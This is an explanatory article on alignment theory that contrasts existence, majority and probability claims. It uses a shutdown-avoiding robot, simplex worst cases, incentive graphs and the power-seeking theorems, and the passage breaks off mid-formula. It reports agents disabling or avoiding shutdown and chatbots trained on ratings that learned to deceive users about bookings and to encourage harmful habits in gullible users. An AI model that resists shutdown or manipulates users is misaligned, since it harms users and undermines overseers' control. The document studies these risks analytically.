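# Existence arguments and typical behaviour in AI alignment: when a provable bad case says something about trained systems

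## What separates "a bad case exists" from "bad cases are likely"?

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems act as their designers intend. Part of its theory consists of existence arguments, which are proofs that at least one environment, goal, program or input leads a system to behave dangerously. Other theorems show that most members of some set lead to dangerous behaviour. People who build or regulate AI usually need to know how often the systems that companies actually train will behave dangerously, and neither kind of theorem is enough to establish that without further premises.

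### A robot with an off switch

Much of this theory uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards. For example, a cleaning robot might spend each hour either cleaning or cutting the wire to its off switch. At the end of each hour, there is a 10% chance that someone switches it off for good, unless it has cut the wire.

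A *policy* is a rule that gives the robot's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each state (switch working, wire cut, off). A *reward function* assigns numbers to states or actions. In this example, it assigns 1 for every hour of cleaning and 0 for anything else. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) models the whole environment as states, actions, transition probabilities and a discount on later rewards. The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every hour of delay. At a factor of 0.9, a point earned an hour from now counts for 0.9 and a point earned in two hours counts for 0.81.

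An *optimal policy* is one with the highest expected total of discounted reward. At a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that only ever cleans can expect 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or about 5.3 points. A robot that first cuts the wire loses an hour but then cleans forever, for an expected total of 0.9 × 10 = 9 points. So the optimal policy cuts the wire, even though the reward function has no term for the switch. At a factor of 0.5, the totals are about 1.8 for only cleaning and 1 for cutting the wire first, so the optimal policy leaves the wire alone. The optimal policy changes at a factor of about 0.76.

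Training a real system need not produce an optimal policy. Developers usually store the policy in a neural network, a function with up to billions of adjustable numbers, and train it by gradient descent. A program repeatedly estimates how a small change to each number would affect the score, then moves all the numbers slightly in the direction that should improve it. The result depends on the starting numbers, the data and when the developers stop.

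### Existence, majority, probability

An *existence claim* is that at least one environment, reward function, policy or input has a given bad property. A *majority claim* is that most members of a set have the property, under a stated way of counting them. A *probability claim* gives the likelihood of the property under the process that actually produces or uses the system. The *reference distribution* is the weighting over cases that defines "most" or "likely".

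Suppose the robot could end up with any of ten policies. Six disable the switch, each by a different method, such as cutting the wire, gluing the button down or barricading the door. The other four leave the switch alone and differ in how they clean. If each policy counts once, most of them disable the switch. But someone might reasonably object that the six are a single behaviour carried out in six ways, whereas the four cleaning styles really are different. Counted that way, only one behaviour in five disables the switch.

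Neither count takes into account how the robot is trained. Suppose the developers train it on recordings of human cleaners and stop early, and that this yields one ordinary cleaning policy 95 times in 100, with the other nine policies sharing the rest equally. The chance of a disabled switch is then about 3%. If the developers instead use a method that reliably finds the policy with the highest discounted reward, using a discount factor of 0.9, they get the wire-cutter practically every time, even though it is only one of the ten policies.

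| Weighting of the ten policies | Weight on those that disable the switch | "At least one does" | "Most do" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each policy counts once | 60% | true | true |
| Each kind of behaviour counts once | 20% | true | false |
| Chances under imitation and early stopping | about 3% | true | false |
| Chances under reliable reward maximisation | about 100% | true | true |

The existence claim holds in every row because it doesn't depend on the weights. It does depend on which policies are in the set, and would be false if the six policies were removed. The majority claim can be true under one reference distribution and false under another, so the choice of how to count matters a great deal in arguments about what training will find. The wire-cutter shows why rarity shouldn't reassure us, since a good optimiser will return the highest-scoring policy even if it is rare.

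An existence proof still refutes the claim that a bad case can never happen. One calculation is enough to show that an optimal robot rewarded for cleaning does not always leave its switch alone. The proof also shows that a guarantee needs a further premise to exclude the counterexample. For this robot, a discount factor below 0.76 or a four-point penalty for cutting the wire would exclude it. The remaining question is whether the premise holds for the system being studied, and answering that more often takes measurement than proof.

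### The simplex method and its worst case

Computer scientists have known about a gap of this kind in linear programming for half a century. Linear programming means finding the values of some variables that maximise a weighted sum within linear limits, as when a factory chooses its product mix. The limits define a polyhedron, and if there is a best solution, one lies at a corner. The simplex method, which George Dantzig introduced in 1947, moves along the edges from corner to better corner. Each move is called a pivot, and a pivot rule determines which improving edge to follow. Dantzig's rule increases the variable that raises the weighted sum most per unit.

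According to *Is Zadeh's Least-Entered Pivot Rule Exponential?* (2025), Victor Klee and George Minty showed in 1972 that Dantzig's pivot rule needs 2^n − 1 pivots on some linear programs with n constraints and n variables. Kitahara and Mizuno (2011), in *Klee-Minty's LP and Upper Bounds for Dantzig's Simplex Method*, give a version small enough to follow by hand. The problem is to maximise x₁ + x₂, where x₁ is at most 1, 2x₁ + x₂ is at most 3, and neither variable is negative. The feasible region has four corners. Starting from (0, 0), with ties going to the lower-numbered variable, the method raises the objective by 1 with each pivot, visiting (1, 0), (1, 1) and finally the best corner, (0, 3), which is adjacent to the start.

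With a third variable and the limit 2x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ ≤ 7, the method makes the same three moves, raises x₃, and then makes the three moves in reverse. It takes seven pivots to visit all eight corners and ends at (0, 0, 7), again one edge from the start. Each further variable doubles the number of pivots and adds one, so 30 variables take more than a billion. In this version, a different tie-break would have reached the optimum in a single pivot. But the exponential count does not depend on ties, since *Wolfe's Minimum-Norm-Point Method Generalizes the Simplex Method* (2026) contains a proof of the same count for a form of the program on which Dantzig's rule never encounters a tie.

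In practice, the number of pivots grows only linearly, as Bach, Black and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Smoothed Analysis*, and the method remains an essential part of all linear programming software. Early attempts to explain the gap between the worst case and practice averaged over random programs. Karl-Heinz Borgwardt and Stephen Smale showed that variants of the method take polynomially many pivots on average, meaning that the count grows no faster than a fixed power of the program's size. These averages were correct, but the reference distribution was doubtful because random programs look little like the ones people solve. Spielman and Teng (2008), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, quote the mathematician Alan Edelman, who called it a mistake to link a random matrix with the intuitive idea of a typical one.

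Spielman and Teng's own proposal combines the worst case with an average. Write C(x) for the number of steps on input x. Worst-case cost is the maximum of C(x) over all inputs of a given size, and average-case cost is the expectation of C(x) when x comes from a chosen distribution. Smoothed cost is

max over x of E[ C(x + σ‖x‖g) ],

where g is Gaussian noise, ‖x‖ measures the magnitude of the input and σ sets the relative size of the noise. An adversary picks the worst program, noise then shifts every coefficient a little, and the cost is the average over the noise. For a simplex method with one particular pivot rule, the shadow-vertex rule, Spielman and Teng proved that this cost is polynomial in the size of the program and in 1/σ. As σ shrinks to zero the measure turns back into the worst case, and when σ is very large it becomes an ordinary average. Bad programs exist, then, but around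 each of them the neighbouring programs are fast on average.

It is less clear how well the theorem explains the simplex method's speed in practice, because whether a bad case is fragile depends on how it is disturbed. Bach and colleagues point out that in most practical programs fewer than 0.1% of the coefficients are non-zero, while Gaussian noise makes the zeros non-zero too. If the noise changes only the non-zero coefficients, Bland's pivot rule still takes exponentially many steps near a Klee-Minty cube. In *U-Examples*, Hosseini (2026) tried this kind of noise with Dantzig's rule on a 12-variable cube, where visiting every vertex takes 4,095 pivots. With 1% noise, at least three quarters of the samples still took all 4,095. The median fell to 598 at 10% noise and 78 at 25%. But rescaling each constraint to unit length, which changes neither the polyhedron nor the optimum, reduced the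 count to 23 pivots without any noise.

Bach and colleagues therefore modelled the software as well as the inputs. They read source code and manuals, talked to developers, and found that every major solver shifts a linear program's limits by tiny random amounts and accepts answers within a tolerance of about one in a million. For a simplex method with these features, on sensibly scaled programs, they proved a polynomial bound without adding noise to the constraint coefficients. The bound depends partly on the width of the polyhedron, which they measured on standard benchmark problems. Their proof still assumes exact arithmetic and the shadow-vertex rule, which they chose to keep the mathematics tractable. But it looks like the better explanation, because a sceptic can check most of its premises against real solvers and data.

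### Polyhedra with no short path

On a Klee-Minty cube, a short path exists but the pivot rule misses it. In 1957 Warren Hirsch conjectured that a path of at most n − d edges connects any two corners of a polyhedron with d dimensions and n flat sides. *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial* (2026) notes that such a bound would have neatly explained why the simplex method rarely needs many pivots. A pivot rule would still have had to find the path, however. Francisco Santos refuted the conjecture with a polyhedron that exceeds the bound by about 5%. That excess is too small to matter in practice, and researchers turned to the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which holds that some polynomial in n and d bounds the distance between corners.

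The polynomial Hirsch conjecture is false. Some polyhedra have corners so far apart that the number of edges between them grows faster than any polynomial. OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof on 24 November 2026, with a certificate from Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) describes the disproof. Kalai had run a collaborative project on the question in 2010.

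This is a stronger existence claim than Klee and Minty's because the order of the quantifiers is different. Klee and Minty took a rule and built a polyhedron on which that rule is slow, but another rule could still be fast on it. On the new polyhedra, every rule is slow if the walk starts at one of two distant corners and the optimum is at the other. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, concludes that no simplex method that visits only exact corners can run in polynomial time on every input.

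The disproof changes very little for users of the method. Huiberts, one of the researchers behind the solver-based analysis, relays an AI model's estimate that the smallest polyhedron in the construction has 10^(10^19) dimensions. She thinks it matters more that real solvers do not keep to exact corners. They shift the limits and stop within a tolerance, so the polynomial bound for such solvers still holds. Together, the bound and the disproof give a small positive result, a proof that shifting the limits speeds up the method. Linear programming itself is no harder than before. On the same day, OpenAI released an algorithm for it that takes a polynomial number of arithmetic steps, regardless of how many digits the coefficients have.

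### What alignment results range over

The simplex debate was about one natural set, linear programs, and there were decades of records of the ones people solve. Alignment results are about several sets. Incentive graphs cover every environment that fits a given causal diagram. The power-seeking theorems count reward functions. Reward-hacking theorems compare two reward functions across a set of policies, undecidability results concern all programs, and a jailbreak is a single input that makes a model misbehave. Counting arguments concern the trained networks that would fit the same data.

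Two of these sets have a reference distribution, at least in principle. A company can sample inputs from its usage logs, and it can sample trained networks by repeating a training run, though each run costs money. Nobody samples reward functions or programs from a known source in this way, so whoever states the theorem chooses the weighting, and a reader has to ask how that weighting relates to training.

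## What does an incentive graph prove about an agent?

A causal influence diagram, or incentive graph, shows which variables in an environment affect which others and where an agent's decision fits among them, but not how strong the effects are. In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues recommend this analysis because it can help predict a system's behaviour without a full understanding of its internal workings. A graph can prove that an agent has no incentive to influence a certain variable, but it can't prove that the agent has one, only that some environment with the same graph would create one.

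### From a graph to a full model

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a recommender system that chooses posts for a user and is rewarded for clicks. The choice of posts is the *decision node*, drawn as a square. The clicks are the *utility node*, drawn as a diamond, and the agent's task is to maximise this node's value. The rest of the environment is represented by *structure nodes*, drawn as circles. In this example, they are the user's original opinions, the system's model of those opinions, and the user's opinions after seeing the posts.

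Arrows run from cause to effect and never form a loop. The posts affect the user's later opinions, and both affect the clicks. An arrow into a decision node, called an *information link*, shows what the agent can observe when it decides. In this example, the only information link comes from the system's model of the user.

Adding *structural functions* to a graph makes it a full model. Each node except the decision gets a function that computes its value from the nodes with arrows into it and from a random input, which accounts for whatever the graph omits. The agent supplies the decision node's function, which is called the policy.

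Everitt and colleagues allow only one decision per graph, but that decision can be the choice of a whole policy for an MDP, so a graph can represent the cleaning robot from the previous section. The robot's policy affects whether the off switch works, which affects how long the robot keeps cleaning. The discount factor, which determined whether the optimal robot cuts the wire, is not in the graph because it is part of the utility function.

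### Three incentives and the word "admits"

Everitt and colleagues analyse several properties of such models, three of which matter here. A variable has *value of information* if the agent could reach a higher expected utility by observing it before deciding. To test for this, one checks whether the best achievable expected utility is higher with an information link from the variable to the decision than without one. The decision must not affect the variable, since the link would then close a loop.

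There is a *response incentive* on a variable if every optimal policy responds to it, meaning that forcing the variable to another value would change the decision in some circumstances. Suppose a university predicts applicants' grades from their high schools, and race affects which school an applicant attended. If the school helps to predict grades, every optimal predictor may respond to race, even though race is not one of its inputs. Designers sometimes want a response incentive, for example on a shutdown button.

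An *instrumental control incentive* concerns variables that the agent can influence. Write U for the agent's utility and X_d for the value that a variable X would take if the agent made some other decision d. Then U_{X_d} is the utility when the agent keeps its actual decision but X changes to X_d. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for some d and every optimal policy π*,

E_π*[ U_{X_d} | observations ] ≠ E_π*[ U | observations ].

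In other words, if the agent's decision could act on X separately from everything else it affects, the choice would matter to its utility.

These definitions apply to a full model. A graph without functions can only *admit* an incentive, which means at least one model compatible with the graph has it. Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node.

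One half of the proof, called soundness, shows that there can be no incentive without a path from the decision through X to the utility. If no path leads from the decision to X, changing the decision does not change X. If no path leads from X to the utility, changing X does not change the utility. In both cases U_{X_d} equals U, whatever the functions are.

The other half, completeness, requires only one example for each graph that has a path. In the simplest example, each variable on the path copies the one before it, so the decision's value passes unchanged through X and determines the utility. Any other effects in the graph can be set to zero. This makes the incentive on X as strong as possible, but the proof gives no reason to think that real environments work this way.

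A missing path therefore rules out the incentive in every compatible model, while a path shows only that some compatible model has it. Completeness means that no test using the graph alone could be more precise, so a "sound and complete" criterion may still not detect incentives reliably. The criteria for value of information and response incentives have the same asymmetry, but they must also account for observations that an optimal agent can ignore.

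### One graph, three recommenders

A numerical example for the recommender shows how much a path in the graph leaves undetermined. Suppose the system can show either calm or heated posts to a user who starts out moderate. Heated posts polarise the user, while calm posts change nothing. A moderate user clicks on 10 of every 100 calm posts and 8 of every 100 heated posts. Being polarised adds the same number of clicks to either total, and the three models below differ only in this number.

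| Clicks added by polarisation | Total for calm posts | Total for heated posts | Optimal posts | Total if only the opinion changes | Control incentive on opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | calm | 10 | no |
| 0.01 | 10 | 8.01 | calm | 10.01 | yes |
| 5 | 10 | 13 | heated | 8 | yes |

The fifth column keeps the optimal posts but gives the user the opinion that the other posts would have produced. In the middle row this raises the total by a hundredth of a click, which is enough to satisfy the definition. But the optimal system shows calm posts and doesn't change the user's opinion. The same is true for any bonus below 2 clicks, because without the bonus, heated posts get 2 fewer clicks than calm ones. Even someone who knew the real functions and had found an incentive would have to check whether the optimal policy acts on it.

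A tiny incentive can still determine behaviour when the options are otherwise almost equal. If moderate users clicked equally often on both kinds of post, a perfect optimiser would polarise every user to gain the extra hundredth of a click. A trained system would first have to detect the difference, which is one click in 10,000 posts. At a click rate of 10%, the difference would reach two standard errors after about 70 million posts of each kind.

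### Removing the path

Everitt and colleagues also show how to remove the path by changing the objective. They reward the system for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original preferences, rather than for actual clicks. The posts still affect the user's later opinions, but no arrow leads from those opinions to the utility.

In the example, predicted clicks are 10 for calm posts and 8 for heated ones in all three models. The optimal system therefore shows calm posts, even where polarisation would have brought in 5 more real clicks. The designers did not need to measure the effect of polarisation to get this result, because the absence of a path guarantees no incentive on opinion under any functions that fit the new graph.

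This guarantee depends on the graph being correct. Everitt and colleagues warn that the predictor must estimate what the original user would click on, without including the effects of earlier posts, for example by training on posts offered individually. If the developers of the third model instead used logs from users who had seen only calm or only heated posts, the predictor would learn totals of 10 and 13, and the system would go back to polarising people.

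The guarantee also doesn't cover side effects. If moderate users clicked on 12 heated posts in 100, the redesigned system would choose heated posts and polarise the user just as much, even though it would have no control incentive on opinion, since it would gain nothing from the change.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results cannot be used to compare the strengths of different incentives. The analyst also has to know the causal structure, although much of it often follows from the designers' choices. The diagrams are poorly suited to causal relations that change over time.

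### What "almost all" adds

Some theorems hold for *almost all* environments, which is much stronger than holding for at least one. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that chooses optimally in its original environment and after any of a large set of known changes, such as someone fixing a variable at a certain value. One can reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of everything that affects the agent's utility from how its policy varies with these changes. The agent must therefore have learned a causal model, in the sense that its policy contains the same information.

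There are exceptions, such as a variable that might affect only the spread of the utility and never its average, so we can't learn about it from optimal decisions. To show how rare such cases are, Richens and Everitt describe each environment by a list of probabilities and utilities between 0 and 1, which makes it a point in a many-dimensional cube. The exceptions satisfy exact polynomial equations whose solutions take up no volume in the cube, just as a line takes up no area in a square.

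In the previous section, the majority among the robot's ten policies depended on the counting method. An "almost all" theorem largely avoids that problem, because every smooth probability distribution over the cube assigns the exceptions zero probability. But when people design the environment, the distribution may not be smooth. Most coefficients in practical linear programs are exactly zero, and the redesigned recommender works because its designers set one effect to exactly zero.

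The recommender also shows why "almost all" gives no information about size. With the original objective, there is a control incentive on opinion for every value of the polarisation bonus except zero, and therefore for almost all values, but a bonus of 0.01 counts just as much as a bonus of 5. The original theorem does not cover this case, since Richens and Everitt assume that the agent's decision does not affect its utility through the environment. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result on causal models to agents whose actions do affect their environment.

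Weak effects can be common even where zero effects have probability zero. Suppose the decision affects X with strength a, X affects the utility with strength b, and the effect along the path is ab. If a and b are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, the probability that ab is smaller than some threshold λ in absolute value is

λ(1 + ln(1/λ)).

For a threshold of 0.1, this is 33%. It rises to about 60% with three links in the path and about 80% with four. Under this reference distribution, most long paths carry little influence, although almost none carry exactly zero.

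Researchers who infer causes from data have a similar problem with *faithfulness*, the assumption that variables are statistically independent only where the causal graph implies it. *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (2012) calls the zero-volume argument perhaps the most common defence of this assumption. Methods that must work on finite data need the stronger assumption that no relevant dependence is close to zero, and the set of cases it excludes has nonzero volume. *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (2012) derives bounds on that volume for parameters distributed uniformly between −1 and 1.

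*Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (2024) uses "typical" in a different sense that doesn't involve probabilities. It proves that every unfaithful distribution has faithful ones arbitrarily close to it. This result also doesn't show how strong the dependences usually are.

The strength of a causal link matters once an agent is less than optimal. Richens and Everitt prove a second theorem for agents whose expected utility may fall short of the optimum by up to a fixed amount. An observer can recover an approximate causal model from such an agent, with errors that shrink as the agent improves, but may miss weak causal links. The theorem still requires the agent to perform well under a very large set of changes, and Richens and Everitt expect agents with narrower abilities to reveal less.

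### Incentives and intentions

An incentive is a property of the agent's situation, and two agents in the same situation may act for different reasons. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in terms of those reasons. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if guaranteeing that outcome under some alternative action would make the alternative just as good for the agent. In one of the paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If the insurer were going to pay anyway, Bob would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. He would still start it if something else were certain to destroy the car, so he does not intend to destroy the car.

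Ward and colleagues prove that intention has the same path criterion as an instrumental control incentive. An agent can intend an outcome only if a path runs from its decision through the outcome to its utility. If such a path exists, the agent intends the outcome under some set of functions and some policy. This is again an existence claim, now about policies as well as environments.

The paper's recommender example shows why the policy matters. A user prefers either comedy or drama, watches anything that matches that preference, and always watches addictive content. The system gets a reward of 1 whenever the user watches. It can get the maximum reward by matching the user's preference or by always serving addictive content, so both policies are optimal. Even a complete model of this environment would not be enough to predict which policy training will produce.

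Ward and colleagues propose inferring an agent's intentions by guaranteeing the outcome and checking whether the agent changes its behaviour. They apply the test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. One agent had trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When the experimenters put the coin directly in front of it, the agent ignored the coin and kept running to the end of the level, so the test indicates that it did not intend to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in various places, went for the coin. Both agents were rewarded for collecting coins during training, so an analyst would have drawn the same graph for both.

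The test is harder to apply to language models. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. A literal reading of the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two interpretations. GPT-4 may not have connected the instructions with C-4 until the user named it, in which case it had no such intention. Or it may have understood them all along and given more weight to avoiding harm once the user mentioned C-4, in which case the literal reading may be right. Their definition assumes that an agent uses a causal model in a robustly optimal way, and they say it is unclear how far language models do this.

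### Chatbots trained on user ratings

The most direct way to find out whether an agent will act on an incentive is to train one. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users. Their main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training and initially behaved well in nearly all of the test conversations.

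Other language models played the users and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. The users asked for help with personal problems such as gambling, help with bookings, advice on risky choices, or opinions on politics. In each round, the researchers trained the chatbot on the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations as good examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as bad ones, then collected new conversations with the updated version.

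The advice setting comes closest to the recommender graph. The chatbot's reply affects whether the user does something harmful, and simulated users who do it have a good experience and give higher ratings later in the conversation. During training, the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users took the harmful action. In the booking setting, the booking tool always failed and users could not see the error, so the chatbot learned to claim that it had made the booking.

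Both results came from simulations in which every user gave *gameable* feedback, meaning that harmful behaviour could earn a good rating. Williams and colleagues also tried mixing in users whose feedback was not gameable, for the conversations about personal problems. Even when only 2% of users gave gameable feedback, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while giving the others appropriate advice.

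Targeting such a small minority requires good clues. Suppose the chatbot gains as much by encouraging a bad habit in a gameable user as it loses by doing so in anyone else. Then encouraging the habit produces an average gain only if the user is more likely than not to be gameable. If 2% of users are gameable, a clue meets that condition only if it is more than 49 times as common among them as among the rest. The experiment supplied such clues, because the chatbot saw a profile of each user and the gameable users' profiles suggested that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot.

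In a follow-up, half of the users were gameable, but the opening information was identical for both groups, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others. Williams and colleagues expect these rates to depend on the share of gameable users. In another variant, the only clue to whether a user was gameable was whether their favourite colour was red or blue, and the chatbot learned to use this clue faster than it had learned to use signs of gullibility.

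Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data made little difference in the personal-problem conversations, even when it made up 75% of the training data. When the researchers used another model to filter out harmful conversations, the booking chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of making them. In the 2% experiment, the trained model scored no differently from the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

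The study shows that a common type of training, starting from a well-behaved model, can find and exploit a large incentive within a few rounds. An incentive graph cannot show this. The researchers saw the same pattern in three Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. But they chose the functions themselves, much as in a completeness proof, and rewarded harmful replies. They describe some settings as unrealistic, including the booking tool that always fails and the harmful choices that turn out well. They say they aimed to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible settings, not to estimate how often it does in the real world.

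Training also did not always make full use of longer-term opportunities to influence users. With conversations of up to ten turns, it became unstable and did not produce significantly more harm than with one or two turns. Williams and colleagues attribute this to the training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective.

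## Do the power-seeking theorems show that most goals favour seeking power?

Unlike incentive graphs, which cover many environments at once, the power-seeking theorems keep one environment fixed and vary the agent's goal. They show that in environments with certain symmetries, at least as many goals favour keeping options open as favour giving them up. This majority claim depends heavily on how one counts goals, and it doesn't give the probability that a trained system will seek power.

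The informal idea is older than the theorems. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that even a chess-playing robot would resist shutdown, copy itself and acquire resources unless its designers took special precautions. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the idea in its usual form, the *instrumental convergence thesis*. It holds that certain things, such as staying in operation or having resources, would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

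### Measuring an agent's options

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this idea into mathematics for MDPs with finitely many states and rewards that depend only on the state. They describe a policy by where it takes the agent. A policy's *visit distribution* gives the expected number of visits to each state, with later visits discounted:

f(x) = Σₜ γᵗ · P(the agent is in state x at time t),

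where γ is the discount factor. Multiplying each state's visits by its reward and adding up the results gives the policy's value. The set of visit distributions available from a state therefore describes everything the agent can do from there, before anyone has chosen a reward function.

At a discount factor of 0.9, the visits always add up to 10. A robot that is permanently off has only one visit distribution, with 10 visits to "off". A robot in a kitchen next to a hall has more than one. It can stay where it is (10 visits to the kitchen) or move to the hall and stay there (1 visit to the kitchen and 9 to the hall). It can also go back and forth between the two rooms, but no reward function makes that better than both of the other plans.

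Turner and colleagues define an agent's power as its average ability to achieve a range of goals. They write the formal quantity in capitals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[ V*_R(s, γ) − R(s) ].

V*_R(s, γ) is the highest expected total discounted reward from state s under reward function R, and E averages over a distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect, and the factor in front converts the total into a reward per step. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the POWER of "off" is 1/2, the average of one draw, and the POWER of the kitchen is 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

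### What counts as "most"

These values depend on the distribution of reward functions. If every reward function in the distribution rewarded only "off", then "off" would have the most POWER. To get results that hold for every distribution, Turner and colleagues compare each reward function with its rearrangements. The *orbit* of a reward function is the set of all reward functions you can get by permuting which state gets which reward.

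*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a small example based on Pac-Man. The player can die to a nearby ghost, reach a cherry or reach an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. Dying is best in two of them, and surviving to reach the cherry or the apple is best in the other four.

In the theorems, one quantity is at least as large as another "for most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many reward functions make the first quantity strictly larger as make it strictly smaller. "Most" can therefore mean exactly half, not counting ties. The same definition applies to orbits of distributions, which are formed by permuting the states in the same way.

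One of the two main theorems is that states with more options have more POWER. Suppose swapping certain pairs of states turns every visit distribution available from state B into one available from state A. (The theorem ignores plans that are never uniquely optimal, such as going back and forth between the kitchen and the hall.) Then A has at least as much POWER as B for most reward functions, at every discount factor. The proof pairs up the reward functions in each orbit. If a reward function gives B more POWER, applying the swap produces a partner that gives A more. Different reward functions have different partners, so those that favour B can't be in the majority.

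The other theorem is that keeping options open tends to be optimal. If the visit distributions available after one action include a copy of those available after another, then, under some conditions on reachability, the first action is optimal for at least as many members of each orbit as the second.

Turner and colleagues prove a further result for agents that care only about their long-run average reward, the limit as γ approaches 1. This average depends only on where the agent ends up. For any given state, an optimal policy for most reward functions does not end up staying there. If shutdown is a single state with no way out, most reward functions therefore favour avoiding it.

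### When the conditions fail

Critics on AI alignment forums have objected that the theorems don't cover environments where agents can retrace their steps or where chance plays a role. The papers partly support this objection. In the theorem on keeping options open, the POWER result requires that the agent cannot return to its starting state after taking the action that leaves it fewer options, so it doesn't apply to a robot choosing between two doors that open both ways. The optimality result requires that the agent can reach the states in question only by first taking one of the two actions, so it wouldn't apply if a third door led to the same rooms.

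Reversible choices matter less, however. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, the states' POWER differs by at most 1 − γ times the range of the rewards, where γ is the discount factor. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, that is 0.01. The long-run theorem allows agents to retrace their steps, but it determines only where optimal agents tend to end up, not which action they take first.

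Chance is a more serious problem. The theorems cover stochastic environments as well as deterministic ones, but Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness makes the long-run theorem's symmetry condition hard to satisfy. Suppose a robot can either switch itself off for good or stay on, and that if it stays on, it spends half its time in each of two rooms whatever it does. If one of the three states (off, the first room or the second room) has reward 1 and the others have 0, staying on is optimal in two of the three possible arrangements. If two of the states have reward 1 and the other has 0, switching off is optimal in two of the three. Neither choice is optimal in most arrangements of both sets of rewards, so "most" goals, in the theorems' sense, favour neither.

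An action that leads to more POWER may still be optimal less often. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) gives a counterexample in which seeking POWER is a detour. Going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with a POWER of 2/3, but north is optimal for only a third of reward functions.

To get these numbers, suppose the robot can stay in the north room for good, or go on from there to a north-east corridor, which leads to two more rooms where it can stay. It can also go directly to the corridor. With independent uniform rewards and almost no discounting, the best reward the robot can reach from the north room is the highest of three draws, which averages 3/4. From the corridor, it is the highest of two, which averages 2/3. But the north room has the highest reward of the three only a third of the time. Otherwise, going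 there first just delays the robot, so it is better to go directly to the corridor. POWER depends on how much reward is available on average, not on how often an action is optimal.

POWER also assumes the agent can find its best policy. Turner and colleagues imagine an environment with five final states, two of which the agent can reach only by picking one exact action out of 10^(10^10). If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, an agent that knows about all five states gets 5/6 on average. An agent that knows about only the three easy states gets 3/4, and one that acts at random gets 1/2. In a practical sense, the agent that knows about three states has more power on the side of the environment where the choices are easy to find.

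### Dropping the assumption of optimality

Trained systems are rarely optimal. Turner and Tadepalli therefore replace optimality with *retargetability*, which means that one can switch a decision procedure's choice by permuting the goal it is given. Write θ for the goal or other parameter, and p(A | θ) for the probability that the procedure brings about an outcome in set A. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if there is a permutation φ such that

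p(A | θ) > p(B | θ) implies p(B | φθ) > p(A | φθ).

The pairing argument then works as before, so most members of every orbit favour B. If n different permutations each turn every parameter that favours A into one that favours B, and no two ever produce the same parameter, every orbit has at least n times as many members favouring B as favouring A. In the Pac-Man example, one can swap death with the cherry or the apple, so n is 2.

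Retargetability is a very broad condition. Turner and Tadepalli apply it to a player whose parameter is a number from 1 to 6 and who dies only if the number is 1. The player survives for five of the six values, although it isn't pursuing anything. A player who chooses to die for every value is not retargetable.

A learning algorithm can fail the retargetability condition because it isn't capable enough. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player starts in a room that is hard to leave. Turner and Tadepalli argue that an early algorithm called DQN can't be retargeted to leave the room, because it never discovers what is outside. They expect Go-Explore, which is much better at exploring, to be highly retargetable. They conjecture that better training methods will be more retargetable, since people want methods that can produce agents for many tasks.

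But the result depends on what one permutes. Suppose the player has five possible actions at the start of the game, and all of them are fatal except climbing down the ladder. If the procedure chooses by the rewards of actions, most permutations lead to death. If it chooses by the rewards of final outcomes, most permutations lead the player to climb down. The same theorem applies in both cases. To predict what a real system will do, one would need to know what its training makes it base its choices on.

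Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that they use "reward function" loosely when they use the term to describe a trained agent's goals. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár later tried to extend the argument to learned goals. Turner, however, has disavowed using the theorems as evidence about trained systems.

### How many ways are there to be switched off?

A simple case shows how much the majority owes to the list of states. Suppose an agent can choose to stay for good in a shutdown state or in any of k other states. Their rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, and there is so little discounting that rewards along the way don't matter. The agent then goes to the state with the highest reward. Each of the k + 1 states is equally likely to have it, so shutdown is optimal for a share of

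1/(k + 1)

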